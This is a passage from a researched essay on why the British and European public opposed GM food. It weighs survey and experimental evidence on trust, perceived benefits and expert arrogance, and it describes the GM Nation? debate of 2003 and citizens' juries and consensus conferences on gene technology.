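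Among 4,524 people with definite views on whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it was risky for future generations, 62 per cent saw risks and no benefits. Only 17 per cent of this group agreed that GM food should be encouraged, compared with 52 per cent of those who saw both risks and benefits and 81 per cent of those who saw benefits and no risks.

Support for GM food was more closely tied to seeing a benefit than to seeing no risk. Among people who thought GM food risky, those who also saw a benefit were 35 points more likely to support it. Among people who saw no benefit, those who also saw no risk were only 10 points more likely to support it. Gaskell and colleagues infer that many people never weighed the risks, because they saw no benefit that would justify taking any. If so, reassuring people about safety addressed a concern that most opponents considered secondary.

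The lack of perceived benefits is probably the most serious alternative to the arrogance claim, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The survey question asked about benefits to "many people" rather than to the shopper, so it cannot show that a cheaper or tastier product would have won people over. People who disliked GM food for some other reason may have denied that it had benefits. Perceived risk and benefit together explained only about a quarter of the variation in support. Trust was also relevant, because people who thought that government, industry and shops were doing a good job on biotechnology were more likely to see benefits and less likely to see risks. They were more supportive even when the researchers held perceived risk and benefit constant.

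A lack of benefit doesn't explain the timing either. American soya already offered British shoppers no benefit in 1996, when a third of them opposed GM food. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that Europeans interviewed in 2005 found better health, fewer pesticide residues and less harm to the environment persuasive reasons to buy GM food, but not a lower price or official approval.

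The focus groups suggest that concerns about missing benefits and denied uncertainty were connected. Participants assumed that a new technology would have unforeseen effects, so they wanted a good reason for accepting them. Marris and colleagues describe this as weighing uncertainty against need. A regulator who said that there was no evidence of harm did not address the question that mattered most to participants, whether the purpose justified going ahead. One participant asked, "What is the urgency for this life-scale experiment?"

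### Campaigners, moral objections and large companies

Ministers and scientists often blamed the press and campaign groups. *Worlds apart* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared European newspapers with the Washington Post. According to Mohorčich's summary, coverage of GM food grew more in Europe than in the United States between 1993 and 1996, and public attitudes then worsened more in Europe, although European papers were not reliably more negative than American ones. Gaskell suggested that in technological disputes, more coverage makes people more negative, whatever its tone. Mohorčich doubts that this would hold for a technology that received overwhelmingly favourable coverage. Gaskell's suggestion also does not explain why editors thought the subject worth so much space.

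People in the focus groups appreciated organisations such as Greenpeace for raising awkward questions, but thought them biased and did not look to them for guidance. One typical remark was that "they always exaggerate but at least they ask the questions". It is therefore unlikely that campaigners simply created the opposition. They could still have affected its timing and target, which the focus group evidence does not explain.

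Surveys suggest that moral objections mattered more than concerns about risk. In the 1999 data, perceived usefulness and moral acceptability each predicted support for an application much better than perceived risk did. Hardly anyone supported GM food while thinking it morally wrong. But the survey had no question about what people found wrong with it. In the focus groups, objections to crossing species were not predominant, even among practising Catholics. Much of the moral criticism was of institutions that excluded the public's questions or claimed a certainty they did not have. That kind of moral objection is not easy to separate from resentment of arrogance.

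The same difficulty arises with corporate power. Participants thought that multinational companies set the rules for the whole food sector and that regulators struggled to keep up. Mohorčich, who studied GM food for lessons on introducing meat grown from animal cells, concludes that companies damaged their own prospects by seeming secretive and aggressive. He also notes that they did not expect the reaction because they saw their work as humanitarian and environmentally friendly. But someone who objected to Monsanto owning the seed supply would have had no reason to change her mind if Monsanto had listened politely and carried on.

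*Biotechnology and the European public* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2000) found that Europeans turned against GM food but remained favourable to medical and environmental uses of biotechnology, which counts against a general revolt against scientists. Scientists and regulators were not noticeably humbler in medicine. Still, the focus groups thought that patients got better information than shoppers, and that drugs were tested more strictly and monitored after they went on sale, so people may have felt better treated as patients.

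### The American comparison

The United States offers something close to a natural test of this explanation. Americans ate the same unlabelled soya from the same company, and their regulators also told them it was safe. According to Just Food, about 60 per cent of the food in American shops came from biotechnology products by the end of 1999, with "little evidence of a broad consumer backlash". Opposition in American polls rose by 0 to 8 percentage points from 1995 to 2000, depending on the poll, while in Britain it rose by about 20 points in three years.

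If Monsanto's manner had been enough to cause a backlash, Americans should have had one too. But Americans were much more likely to think GM food useful (69 per cent did, against 46 per cent of Europeans, in the data that Gaskell and colleagues used), and they had not just been through a crisis over official assurances about beef. Lynch and Vogel add that the biotechnology industry employed some 153,000 people in the United States against 39,000 in the European Union, and that the main companies behind GM food were American or Swiss. Europeans could see GM food as something foreigners were imposing on them, which few Americans had reason to think. The comparison can therefore show that arrogance was not sufficient, but not which of the other conditions was decisive.

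In the 2005 survey, Canadians viewed GM food much as Europeans did, while Americans thought it much more beneficial and less risky. Yet Canada remained one of the world's largest growers of GM crops, with 6 per cent of the global area in 2016. Even in the United States, GM potatoes disappeared after restaurant and catering chains told farmers they feared campaigns against their chips. Large buyers' expectations of how customers would act could matter as much as what most customers thought.

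### Whether distrust comes before opposition or after it

The evidence so far leaves open the possibility that people first disliked GM food and then came to distrust its defenders. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, investigated this with an experiment on 1,405 shoppers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. Scholderer's doctoral thesis, *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (2004), describes the method more fully.

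In June and July 1999, interviewers asked people in shopping malls for their views on gene technology in food, then showed each person four beers or four yoghurts, one of them labelled as GM. The GM beer was cheap and took less energy to brew, and the GM yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives. A control group saw only the products. The other participants also received either a four-page brochure with the arguments of both sides or a one-page leaflet about the GM product, which the researchers attributed at random to a consumer association, an industry association or the European Commission. The researchers then measured people's views of the risks and benefits, and their trust in the supposed source. At the end, they told participants that the two associations were invented.

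The information hardly changed anyone's attitude, and it made almost no difference whether people read the balanced brochure or the leaflet. People's existing attitudes seemed to shape their trust in the source. Those who had started out more favourable to GM food judged the source more trustworthy, whichever organisation it was, while opponents were more likely to think that whoever wrote the leaflet was hiding something. In Scholderer's later analysis, attitudes before the experiment accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in how trustworthy people found the source, and the identity of the source for about 6 per cent. Both effects are small, but the arrogance claim predicts that the source would matter more than prior attitudes.

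The results are weaker evidence about the dispute as a whole. The researchers screened out the firmest opponents, so they cannot say how those people would have reacted. They also measured trust in a source people had encountered only minutes earlier, which is very different from an opinion of regulators formed over years. Long-standing distrust of institutions may have shaped the attitudes people brought to the mall, in which case distrust came first and the experiment began too late to detect it.

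A companion study, *The biotechnology communication paradox* (Scholderer and Frewer, 2003), used the same materials, plus conventional advertisements in some countries, and looked at which of four products people preferred. Without any information, about 20 per cent chose the GM product, already below the 25 per cent expected by chance. Among people who had received information, the figure was between 13 and 15 per cent, whichever kind they had seen. Scholderer and Frewer's explanation was that the material reminded people of attitudes they already had rather than changing them. The results challenge both the deficit model and the idea that a better tone was the remedy, because a fair-minded brochure did no better than an advertisement.

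In a 2000 working paper, *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues warned that information might have a different effect where people had not yet made up their minds. By the summer of 1999, few Europeans could have missed the dispute. The researchers also found that perceived honesty had some influence on choice. People were more likely to pick the GM product when the information was about that product and they thought the source was honest. People in Denmark, Italy and Britain thought industry was less honest than the other sources, but people in Germany did not.

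Other experiments have had different results. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a 2015 review, describes auctions in the United States, Britain and France in which attitudes often improved after people read about benefits to health, the environment or the world's food supply. People who were already negative accepted the new information less readily. A recent Italian study, *Consumers' response to genetically modified food*, found almost the reverse: strong opponents were willing to buy GM products once they were well informed, while hesitant people were unmoved. It is hard to draw a general rule from these findings, but they suggest that information can help in some settings and that the null result of 1999 may partly reflect conditions at the time.

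Later surveys separate trust from opposition more clearly. Gaskell and colleagues found that Europeans' trust in university scientists, industry scientists and the biotechnology industry had risen substantially between 1999 and 2005. Optimism about biotechnology was back to its level of 1991. Yet among Europeans with settled views on GM food, 58 per cent still opposed it. Distrust may have helped to create the opposition, but rising trust did not remove it. (The trust questions covered biotechnology as a whole, which people may have associated with medicine.)

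### Whether openness and humility would have helped

Some researchers have asked whether openness reduces public opposition. In July 2016, Vermont became the first American state to require labels on GM food. Companies had long argued that a label would look like a warning. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared the change in opposition in Vermont after the law with the change in the rest of the country over the same period. They estimated that the labels had reduced opposition by 19 per cent.

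That is a better design than most in this field, because the other states show what would probably have happened without the law. But it covers only one small state, where the law was in force briefly before Congress overrode it. Some manufacturers also put the labels on their products nationwide, which would blur the comparison. The result has several possible explanations. A label may signal honesty, give people control over what they buy, or show them that they have been eating GM food for years. The PABE groups wanted labels for more than one of these reasons. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that American students chose the same foods with and without labels, despite their negative attitudes towards GM food. Vermont also introduced its labels during an argument about labelling, whereas Britain's labelled tomato purée did not survive a dispute about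 the whole technology.

Research on scientists' manner is more recent. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (Jonah Koetke, Karina Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 people in all. In three of them, participants read about a scientist who was either high or low in intellectual humility, meaning the willingness to admit that one may be wrong. People trusted the humble scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research. This is good evidence that humility can raise trust in an individual. But the descriptions were short and sharply contrasting, and they covered medical, psychological and climate topics. The studies didn't ask participants to accept a product they disliked from a company that stood to profit, and a regulator's reputation is harder to change than an impression formed from a short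 description.

Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People rated scientists well for competence and lowest for openness, and only 42 per cent thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views. Fairly high trust in experts can evidently coexist with a widespread impression that they do not listen. The survey measured feelings about scientists in general at one point in time, so it cannot show what happens when scientists defend a particular technology. But it suggests that the impression that experts do not listen is much too common to produce a backlash wherever it occurs.

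### How much of the claim survives

Expert arrogance was probably one cause of the opposition to GM food, but it was not enough on its own, and the evidence does not show how much it contributed. The evidence is strongest for one form of arrogance, the denial of uncertainty. People in five countries disliked it and had learnt from earlier cases to distrust it, and it gave them a reason to discount official reassurance. This helps to explain why reassurance failed, but not why opposition rose so much more in Britain than in Spain, or why Americans barely reacted. Explaining those differences requires looking at the amount of press coverage, the presence of organised opponents and the weak case for the products themselves. There is little evidence that rude remarks by ministers or Monsanto's advertisements did much to turn willing buyers against GM food.

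Monsanto's manner may have had more effect on a much smaller group, the buyers for British supermarkets. They told Greenberg in 1998 that the company had forced its products on them, and within a year they had removed GM ingredients from their own brands. If Monsanto had consulted them earlier and kept GM soya separate, some chains might have kept selling labelled GM products to customers who did not mind. Nobody has tested this, and Monsanto would have had to change how it sold its beans as well as how it talked about them.

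## GM Nation?, the British public debate of 2003

By the end of 1999 British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, but the government still had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops. Since 1998 it had been paying for farm-scale trials of crops that survive particular weedkillers, and campaigners had tried to destroy some of the trials. In 2000 ministers set up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), with members from all sides of the dispute, to consider the wider questions that ACRE could not. A year later the commission called for a public debate before any decision to grow the crops commercially. The government agreed, and the debate, called GM Nation?, took place in the summer of 2003.

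Britain had never tried public engagement on this scale. The debate also provides unusually good evidence, because independent researchers observed it from the inside and then asked a representative sample of the country the same questions.

### A late start and a small budget

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the debate in May 2002. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, its official but unpaid evaluators, who joined after planning had begun, describe how it worked in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). A Steering Board that included supporters and opponents of GM crops ran the debate at arm's length from the government. Two expert studies accompanied it, one a review of the science and the other a study of costs and benefits by the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit.

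The board argued with the government over money and time. According to *UK GM debate to include crop trials* (2003), on the anti-GM campaign website GMWatch, the environment department offered £200,000 on top of an initial £250,000. The board also won three extra months. Malcolm Grant, who chaired it, says in the Open University's *GM* that they still "ran the debate on empty the whole time". In the same source, Michael Meacher, the environment minister until 2003, says the government did not really want too many people to take part. Meacher had become a public critic of GM policy, so his account of the motive is less reliable than Grant's account of the money. *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), also on GMWatch, reports that a Commons committee later called the debate "an opportunity missed" and criticised the funding.

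The timetable harmed the debate more than the budget did. The debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, and the two expert studies did not come out until July. Grant had also hoped to include the results of the field trials, but the scientists published them on 16 October, three weeks after the board reported. Participants therefore had not seen the evidence ministers would rely on when they discussed whether Britain should grow these crops.

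### Open meetings, forms and selected groups

In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had not been active in the dispute, to find out which questions mattered to the public. They used the answers to write the material for the main debate. This was a serious attempt to let the public frame the debate, and the topics went well beyond safety.

By the official count, there were 675 meetings open to anyone. Six were large launch events, councils and other organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups ran the rest. About 20,000 people came. Participants and website visitors could also fill in a feedback form with 13 statements to agree or disagree with and space for comments. The board received 36,557 forms.

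The organisers expected the meetings to attract people with strong views, so they also recruited ten "narrow but deep" groups, 77 people in all, from a cross-section of the population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries of what they read and whom they talked to. They filled in the feedback form at the start and again when they returned.

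Recruiters screened out activists. In *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, a critical study of such exercises across Europe, Levidow (2007) objects that this treated people without opinions as the true public and disqualified citizens who had studied the subject. He also notes that the workbook for these groups did not identify who had made each claim. This was a handicap, because the earlier focus groups in five countries had shown that people rely heavily on an institution's record when they judge what it tells them.

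### What the two strands showed

The Steering Board reported on 24 September 2003. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reproduces its analysis of the forms, in which 8 per cent of respondents were happy to eat GM food and 86 per cent were not. In a sample of 2,045 written comments, 54 per cent never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances. Another figure, 49 per cent, was for those who named a condition for growing the crops. Some people must therefore have both refused the crops and set terms for them, which makes the answers less clear-cut than the headlines.

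The selected groups were more doubtful than hostile. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, most of their members began with no fixed position. They shared many of the worries of the people at the open meetings and also opposed early commercial growing. But they wanted to delay the technology rather than abandon it, and were more willing to see possible benefits, such as cheaper medicines.

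After two weeks, participants were more concerned about the risks and felt almost totally uncertain about the long-term effects on health, but they were also more convinced of the medical benefits. The board summed this up as a hardening of attitudes, which is true of the risks but leaves out the growing belief in medical benefits.

Learning about GM did not reassure the people in these groups, which fits poorly with the deficit model. But the groups were small and the organisers had no comparison group, so news coverage, or answering the same questions twice, may explain some of the change in their answers. The result also does not establish how the country would have reacted to the same information.

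The board also concluded from the forms that people who engage more with GM are more likely to oppose it. But their opposition may have led them to engage, because opponents had more reason to go to meetings and visit the website. Nearly three-quarters of those who sent in forms reported that their views had stayed the same, and only 4 per cent reported that their views had changed a lot.

### Why the forms overstated the opposition

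The evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003. MORI's *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The interviewers also used the statements from the feedback form, so the two sets of answers can be compared. The table gives the share who agreed. MORI summarised the last two statements more broadly than the form worded them, as benefits to consumers and to the environment.

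| Statement | Feedback forms | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could mean cheaper food for consumers | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could need less pesticide and fertiliser | 14% | 44% |

The two groups nearly agreed that too little was known about the health effects, but differed over whether GM crops could do any good. Most of the public thought the technology was uncertain and possibly useful, while most of those who sent in forms thought it was uncertain and useless. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) describes British opinion as fragmented, with a great deal of ambivalence alongside outright opposition.

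Filling in a form takes time, and people with strong views are more willing to do it than people who neither support nor oppose GM food. If opponents, who were 36 per cent of the public in the survey, had been ten times as likely as everyone else to return a form, they would have sent in 85 per cent of the forms without anyone changing their mind. A difference that large is quite possible, because fewer than one adult in a thousand returned a form. Collecting more forms would not have helped, because the extra ones would have come from the same sort of people.

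Other details fit this explanation. The South West, with 8 per cent of the population, sent in 22 per cent of the forms. At the six launch meetings, two-thirds of those who answered the evaluators' questionnaire had degrees, compared with about a fifth of British adults.

The board looked for signs of bias by comparing people who had taken part in the debate with the 22 per cent who had only received a form from someone else. It found no significant difference in their views, but this is weak evidence against bias, since people tend to pass forms to friends who think as they do.

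GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict* reports that the biotechnology industry's trade body, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, went further, claiming that a cluster analysis proved campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the forms. Grant rejected the claim. The figure seems to come from the board's own analysis, which put 47 per cent of respondents in an "implacably opposed" cluster and 32 per cent in a "somewhat opposed" one, 79 per cent in total. But people fall into the same cluster because they gave similar answers, which also happens when many people hold the same opinion. The board also read 200 written comments chosen at random and found three that copied the same list of questions. Campaigners may well have urged supporters to fill in the form, but there is little sign that they wrote the answers.

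Opponents of GM food also misused the figures. *The politics of GM in the UK*, a campaigners' account, misreported the 86 per cent who did not want to eat GM food as 86 per cent of "people" firmly opposed to growing it. In Parliament, the Conservative John Whittingdale put public opposition to commercial growing at 90 per cent.

Levidow defends the open meetings by arguing that the industry's complaint assumes a public of isolated individuals with no prior opinions, and that people came because they had no other official occasion to discuss the subject. That is a fair account of why they came, and their reasons deserved an answer, but it doesn't show how many other people agreed with them. Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, said that the survey supported many of the board's conclusions, including widespread concern and the wish for independent regulation, but that outright opposition was "probably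 lower than indicated" in many of the debate's findings.

### Whether the debate changed national opinion

MORI had asked the same question about support for GM food in February and June 2003. Opposition fell from 56 per cent in February to 46 per cent in late June and 36 per cent after the debate. Support stayed at 13 or 14 per cent, and the share who took neither side rose from 25 to 39 per cent.

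Half of the fall had happened by the time the debate was three weeks old, which weakens the case for crediting the debate with it. Unlike the earlier polls, the evaluators' interview also asked people a series of questions about risk before asking for their position. The answers to another question in the same survey point the other way. In July 2002, 36 per cent of a small sample had called GM food unacceptable to them, and in 2003 the figure was 40 per cent. The safest reading is that GM Nation? had no clear effect on national opinion in either direction, and it certainly did not create new supporters.

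In Pidgeon's slides *Perceptions and Public Policy* (2004), 77 per cent of those surveyed thought debates like this one would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies. People who attended the launch meetings had less faith in this one. In *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008), the evaluators report that 78 per cent of the 620 who answered felt they had been able to have their say, and 61 per cent thought the organisers were not pushing a particular view. But 72 per cent doubted that the government would take their feedback seriously, and about 80 per cent thought the event came too late to influence policy. The organisers had no power to remove these doubts about the government. Some participants, Levidow writes, compared what ministers said about GM crops with what they had said about Iraqi weapons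 a few months earlier.

### The decision of March 2004

The farm-scale trials tested whether weedkiller-tolerant GM crops harmed wildlife. Researchers planted half of each field with the GM crop and half with its ordinary equivalent, then counted the weeds and insects in both halves. GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, because the weedkillers farmers could use on them left less for insects and birds to eat. GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize.

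On 9 March 2004 Beckett told the Commons that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape under the conditions tested (Hansard, 2004). It would agree in principle to the maize, Chardon LL, made by the German company Bayer, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. Bayer would have to monitor changes in weedkiller use on ordinary maize, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its European consent after October 2006.

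The weakness in the maize result was that farmers had sprayed much of the ordinary maize in the trials with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was about to phase out, so the trials had compared the GM crop with a method that would soon end. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee had recommended against approval for this reason. Beckett replied that a separate group of scientists had since examined the problem in the journal *Nature* and found that the result still held.

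Several MPs asked what the debate had been for. Beckett said that the AEBC had never intended a referendum, only an exploration of what worried people, and Grant had told audiences around the country the same thing. Beckett then listed what the public wanted, including caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and said that the government's existing and planned rules met those wishes.

Bayer gave up three weeks later. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* quotes the company's complaint that it still did not know the details of the conditions, and that more delay would make a five-year-old variety "economically unviable". Elliot Morley, the environment minister, answered that the government had always meant to assess safety and then let the market decide. The conditions were probably not the only obstacle. Beckett had already told MPs that there was little, if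 any, demand for GM produce, and the Strategy Unit had found only small benefits for British farmers.

### What the debate itself changed

Ministers committed to the trials in 1998, before anyone proposed a debate, and their later decisions on which crops to approve exactly matched the trial results. Participants in the debate had shown little support for growing any of the crops soon, so ministers would have refused the maize too if they had followed the debate. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence on policy minor, because ministers acted on other concerns "with no clear input from the debate results".

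Leaked Cabinet committee minutes support this view. According to the passages Whittingdale quoted in the Commons, the public was unlikely to be receptive to the decision, and ministers had spent the intervening weeks preparing the ground with selected MPs. This suggests that ministers saw public opinion as something to manage after the decision rather than as a reason for it.

The debate may have influenced the accompanying rules. Beckett promised a code of practice to keep GM and ordinary crops apart, and said that the GM industry would have to pay for any scheme to compensate farmers who lost money through contamination. Contamination was one of the most common worries on the forms, but the AEBC had also given separate advice on it, and organic farmers had been lobbying for years. Nobody has shown that ministers would have left these measures out without the debate. Grant did secure one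 concession, a promise from the government to respond publicly to the debate's findings. He knew of no earlier case in which it had done so.

Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues called the debate innovative but flawed in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006). They blamed a lack of expertise in designing such exercises, as well as limits on time, money and political room. Better design could have made the results more representative, but it could not have given the public a say over a decision that ministers had already tied to field trials. The Food Standards Agency tried a smaller format, a citizens' jury, in 2003.

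### Gene-edited crops and the consultation of 2021

No company has since grown a GM crop commercially in Britain, but England has relaxed its rules on gene editing, a newer technique that alters DNA at a chosen point and need not leave a gene from another species in the plant. British law used to treat gene-edited plants as GM organisms. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 created less strict rules in England for those whose changes could also have come about through traditional breeding or natural processes, and the regulations for plants took effect on 13 November 2025. A company must notify the environment department, and ACRE advises on whether the plant qualifies. Food from the plant needs a separate authorisation, on advice from the Food Standards Agency. Shops do not have to label this food as gene-edited, although GM food still needs a label.

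The Act also covers animals, but the 2025 regulations do not. Scotland and Wales had not adopted the new system when it began in England, and Northern Ireland follows European Union rules. The English system may have to change, because in May 2025 Britain and the European Union agreed to negotiate a deal under which Britain would follow European rules on food and plants, with limited exceptions. The European Union has been easing its own rules on gene-edited plants, but not on the same terms as England.

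Ministers consulted the public from January to March 2021 on whether gene-edited organisms should stay under the GM rules, and received more than 6,000 replies. The great majority of individuals and most businesses said they should, while academic institutions tended to disagree. The government published these results that September and announced that it would change the law anyway, because it accepted scientific advice that such organisms posed no greater risk than traditionally bred ones.

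As in 2004, ministers treated the replies as a record of concerns and relied on scientific advice for the decision. They had good reason not to count the replies as votes, since people had again chosen whether to respond. But the opponents of 2003 had at least seen the government refuse two of the three crops, even if for other reasons, whereas in 2021 it did the opposite of what most respondents had asked.

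## Citizens' juries and other lay panels on gene technology

The forms sent to GM Nation? greatly overstated public opposition because the people who sent them had chosen to take part. The organisers of a lay panel instead choose a few people who resemble the wider population, give them evidence and several days to discuss it, and ask for a joint view. Taylor (2003), who directed the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, wrote that a high-profile jury should have been at the centre of the national debate, with its hearings on television or online. He thought its conclusions would represent what any representative group would have decided on the same evidence, and admitted that this approach would be riskier for ministers. Lay panels had been examining gene technology since the 1970s, so there is some evidence for judging his claim.

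### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury usually has 12 to 20 members, who meet for 20 to 50 hours, according to Pimbert and Wakeford (2003) in *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge*, an account of an Indian jury they helped to organise. British and American organisers generally start from the electoral roll and pick people more or less at random. They may keep the subject secret at first, so that strong feelings about it do not determine who agrees to come. Twelve people joined an early British jury on GM food without knowing what they would discuss (*People's jury out on science*, Times Higher Education).

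The sponsor usually writes the question put to the jury. The organisers then invite expert witnesses, who give evidence and answer the jurors' questions. Whoever chooses the witnesses can steer the result, so a well-designed jury has an oversight panel of organisations with opposing interests. The panel for the early British jury included Sainsbury's, the National Farmers' Union and the Consumers' Association, and its members agreed that the witnesses offered a fair balance of views.

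Jurors then deliberate in small groups and as a full group, with facilitators who try to draw out the quieter members. They write their own conclusions, some unanimous and some by majority. Their verdict is not binding, unlike that of a criminal court. Under the model IPPR promoted in Britain in the 1990s, the sponsor promises in advance to publish the verdict and either follow it or explain why not.

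### How a consensus conference works

The consensus conference comes from the Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament set up in the 1980s. Simon Joss and John Durant describe the method in a collection they edited, *Public Participation in Science* (1995). The board advertised for volunteers and chose about 15 of them, balanced by age, sex, education and occupation. The panel spent two weekends learning the basics of the subject, writing questions and helping to choose the experts who would answer them.

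The conference was open to the public and lasted three or four days. The panel questioned the experts, followed up on their answers, and then withdrew to write a report that all its members could accept. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions. The report went to members of parliament.

The main difference from a jury is that lay people control the framing by deciding what to ask. This partly addresses the complaint that experts answer questions nobody asked. However, the panel is less random, since people have to volunteer for a subject they already know about. The first Danish conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on genetically altered animals in its first biotechnology research programme.

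### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 to 1977

The Cambridge panel met eleven years before the first Danish consensus conference. In 1976 Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists themselves had worried that the work might spread resistance to antibiotics or put cancer-causing genes into harmless bacteria. Many of them had met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to propose safety rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its guidelines on these.

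The NIH announced the guidelines on 23 June 1976, and that evening the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing. He told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were lay people, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5 to 4 on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 laboratory containment, the two highest of four levels. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

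The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. His letter, City of Cambridge (1976), explains why he chose lay people. He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and few of those who understood the subject would have an open mind.

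Sullivan chose nine residents himself rather than at random. They included a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse, an academic who studied environmental policy, and two doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. They considered whether P3 research in the city might harm public health. They could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees. They met twice a week for about four months, and Cambridge Day describes them as working like a jury that heard arguments from both sides.

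In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some stricter local rules. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to make these rules law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to write safety manuals, train their staff and test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. They also had to monitor whether the organisms survived in laboratory workers, including their intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a member of the public with no connection to the institution. The city set up its own committee to review every proposal and banned experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than those the board had allowed. It could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

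The Harvard Crimson reported that two scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, Matthew Meselson and George Wald, praised the result. Wald commended the board's "sober judgement".

Cambridge is also the clearest case of a panel affecting a decision, because the council's earlier position is on record. In July it split 5 to 4 over stopping the experiments, and seven months later all nine councillors agreed on the terms for allowing them. The board's advice is the most likely reason, and its detailed recommendations are in the law. But several other university towns also wrote their own rules, so Harvard might have got its laboratory under local restrictions even without the board.

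*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. The industry could have grown there without a board, because Harvard and MIT are in the city. But its growth shows that strict local rules, written partly by lay people, did not drive it away.

### The British consensus conference of 1994

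Britain held its first consensus conference in London in November 1994, fifteen months before the GM tomato purée went on sale. The Science Museum organised it, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of British biology, paid for it. The organisers, including Durant, who later studied the press storm of 1999, chose a panel of 16 volunteers. The panel followed the Danish method of two preparatory weekends and a three-day public conference.

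The panel asked about the risks and benefits of plant biotechnology, its effects on consumers and the environment, its morality and the patents on it. It concluded with qualified support for the technology. Members thought it could do real good but wanted tighter regulation and clear labels.

The British report had little effect. The Danish conferences reported to the parliament that had set up the body running them, but neither the British Parliament nor any ministry had asked for the British report, so nobody had to answer it. The funder also had an interest in the research, and critics suspected that the exercise was meant to reassure people.

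The request for labels is the most striking detail in hindsight, because it came two years before the unlabelled soya. If ministers had been obliged to respond in 1994, they would have had to take a position on labelling before the issue became urgent. That might not have changed much, because European trade rules limited what Britain could do alone.

### Prajateerpu, a jury of Indian farmers, 2001

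Prajateerpu ("people's verdict" in Telugu) was a citizens' jury that met from 25 June to 1 July 2001 in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh to consider the future of farming there. The state government's Vision 2020 plan, supported by the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), proposed larger farms, more machinery and genetic engineering. The government expected the share of people living off the land to fall from 70 to 40 per cent. Small farmers had had almost no part in drawing up the plan. Two British research institutes, the University of Hyderabad and two Indian networks concerned with biodiversity organised the jury.

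The jurors watched half-hour videos of three possible futures: Vision 2020, organic farming for export, and local self-reliance with little long-distance trade. They could choose one, combine them or write their own. Of the 19 jurors, 18 were small farmers, 14 were women, and most came from low castes or tribal communities. They questioned 13 witnesses, including a senior state official and a representative of the seed company Syngenta, and had as much time for questions as the witnesses had for evidence. When the Syngenta witness linked GM crops to the need to feed a growing population, a farmer asked why, if food was short, his house was full of produce he could not sell.

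The jury rejected most of Vision 2020, including GM crops and the loss of farm livelihoods. It wanted diverse crops, farming that built on local knowledge and community control over resources.

One of the jurors, Mrs Anjamma, presented the verdict at the British parliament in March 2002, and the press began asking why British aid was supporting the plan. The dispute that followed was more about the jury than the farming. The head of DFID in India complained to both British institutes that their report contained "gross misinformation". According to *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (Wakeford and Pimbert, 2004), one of them, the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), then removed the report from its bookshop. In June the directors of both institutes added a disclaimer to the electronic copies. The other institute withdrew the disclaimer that December, but IDS kept it.

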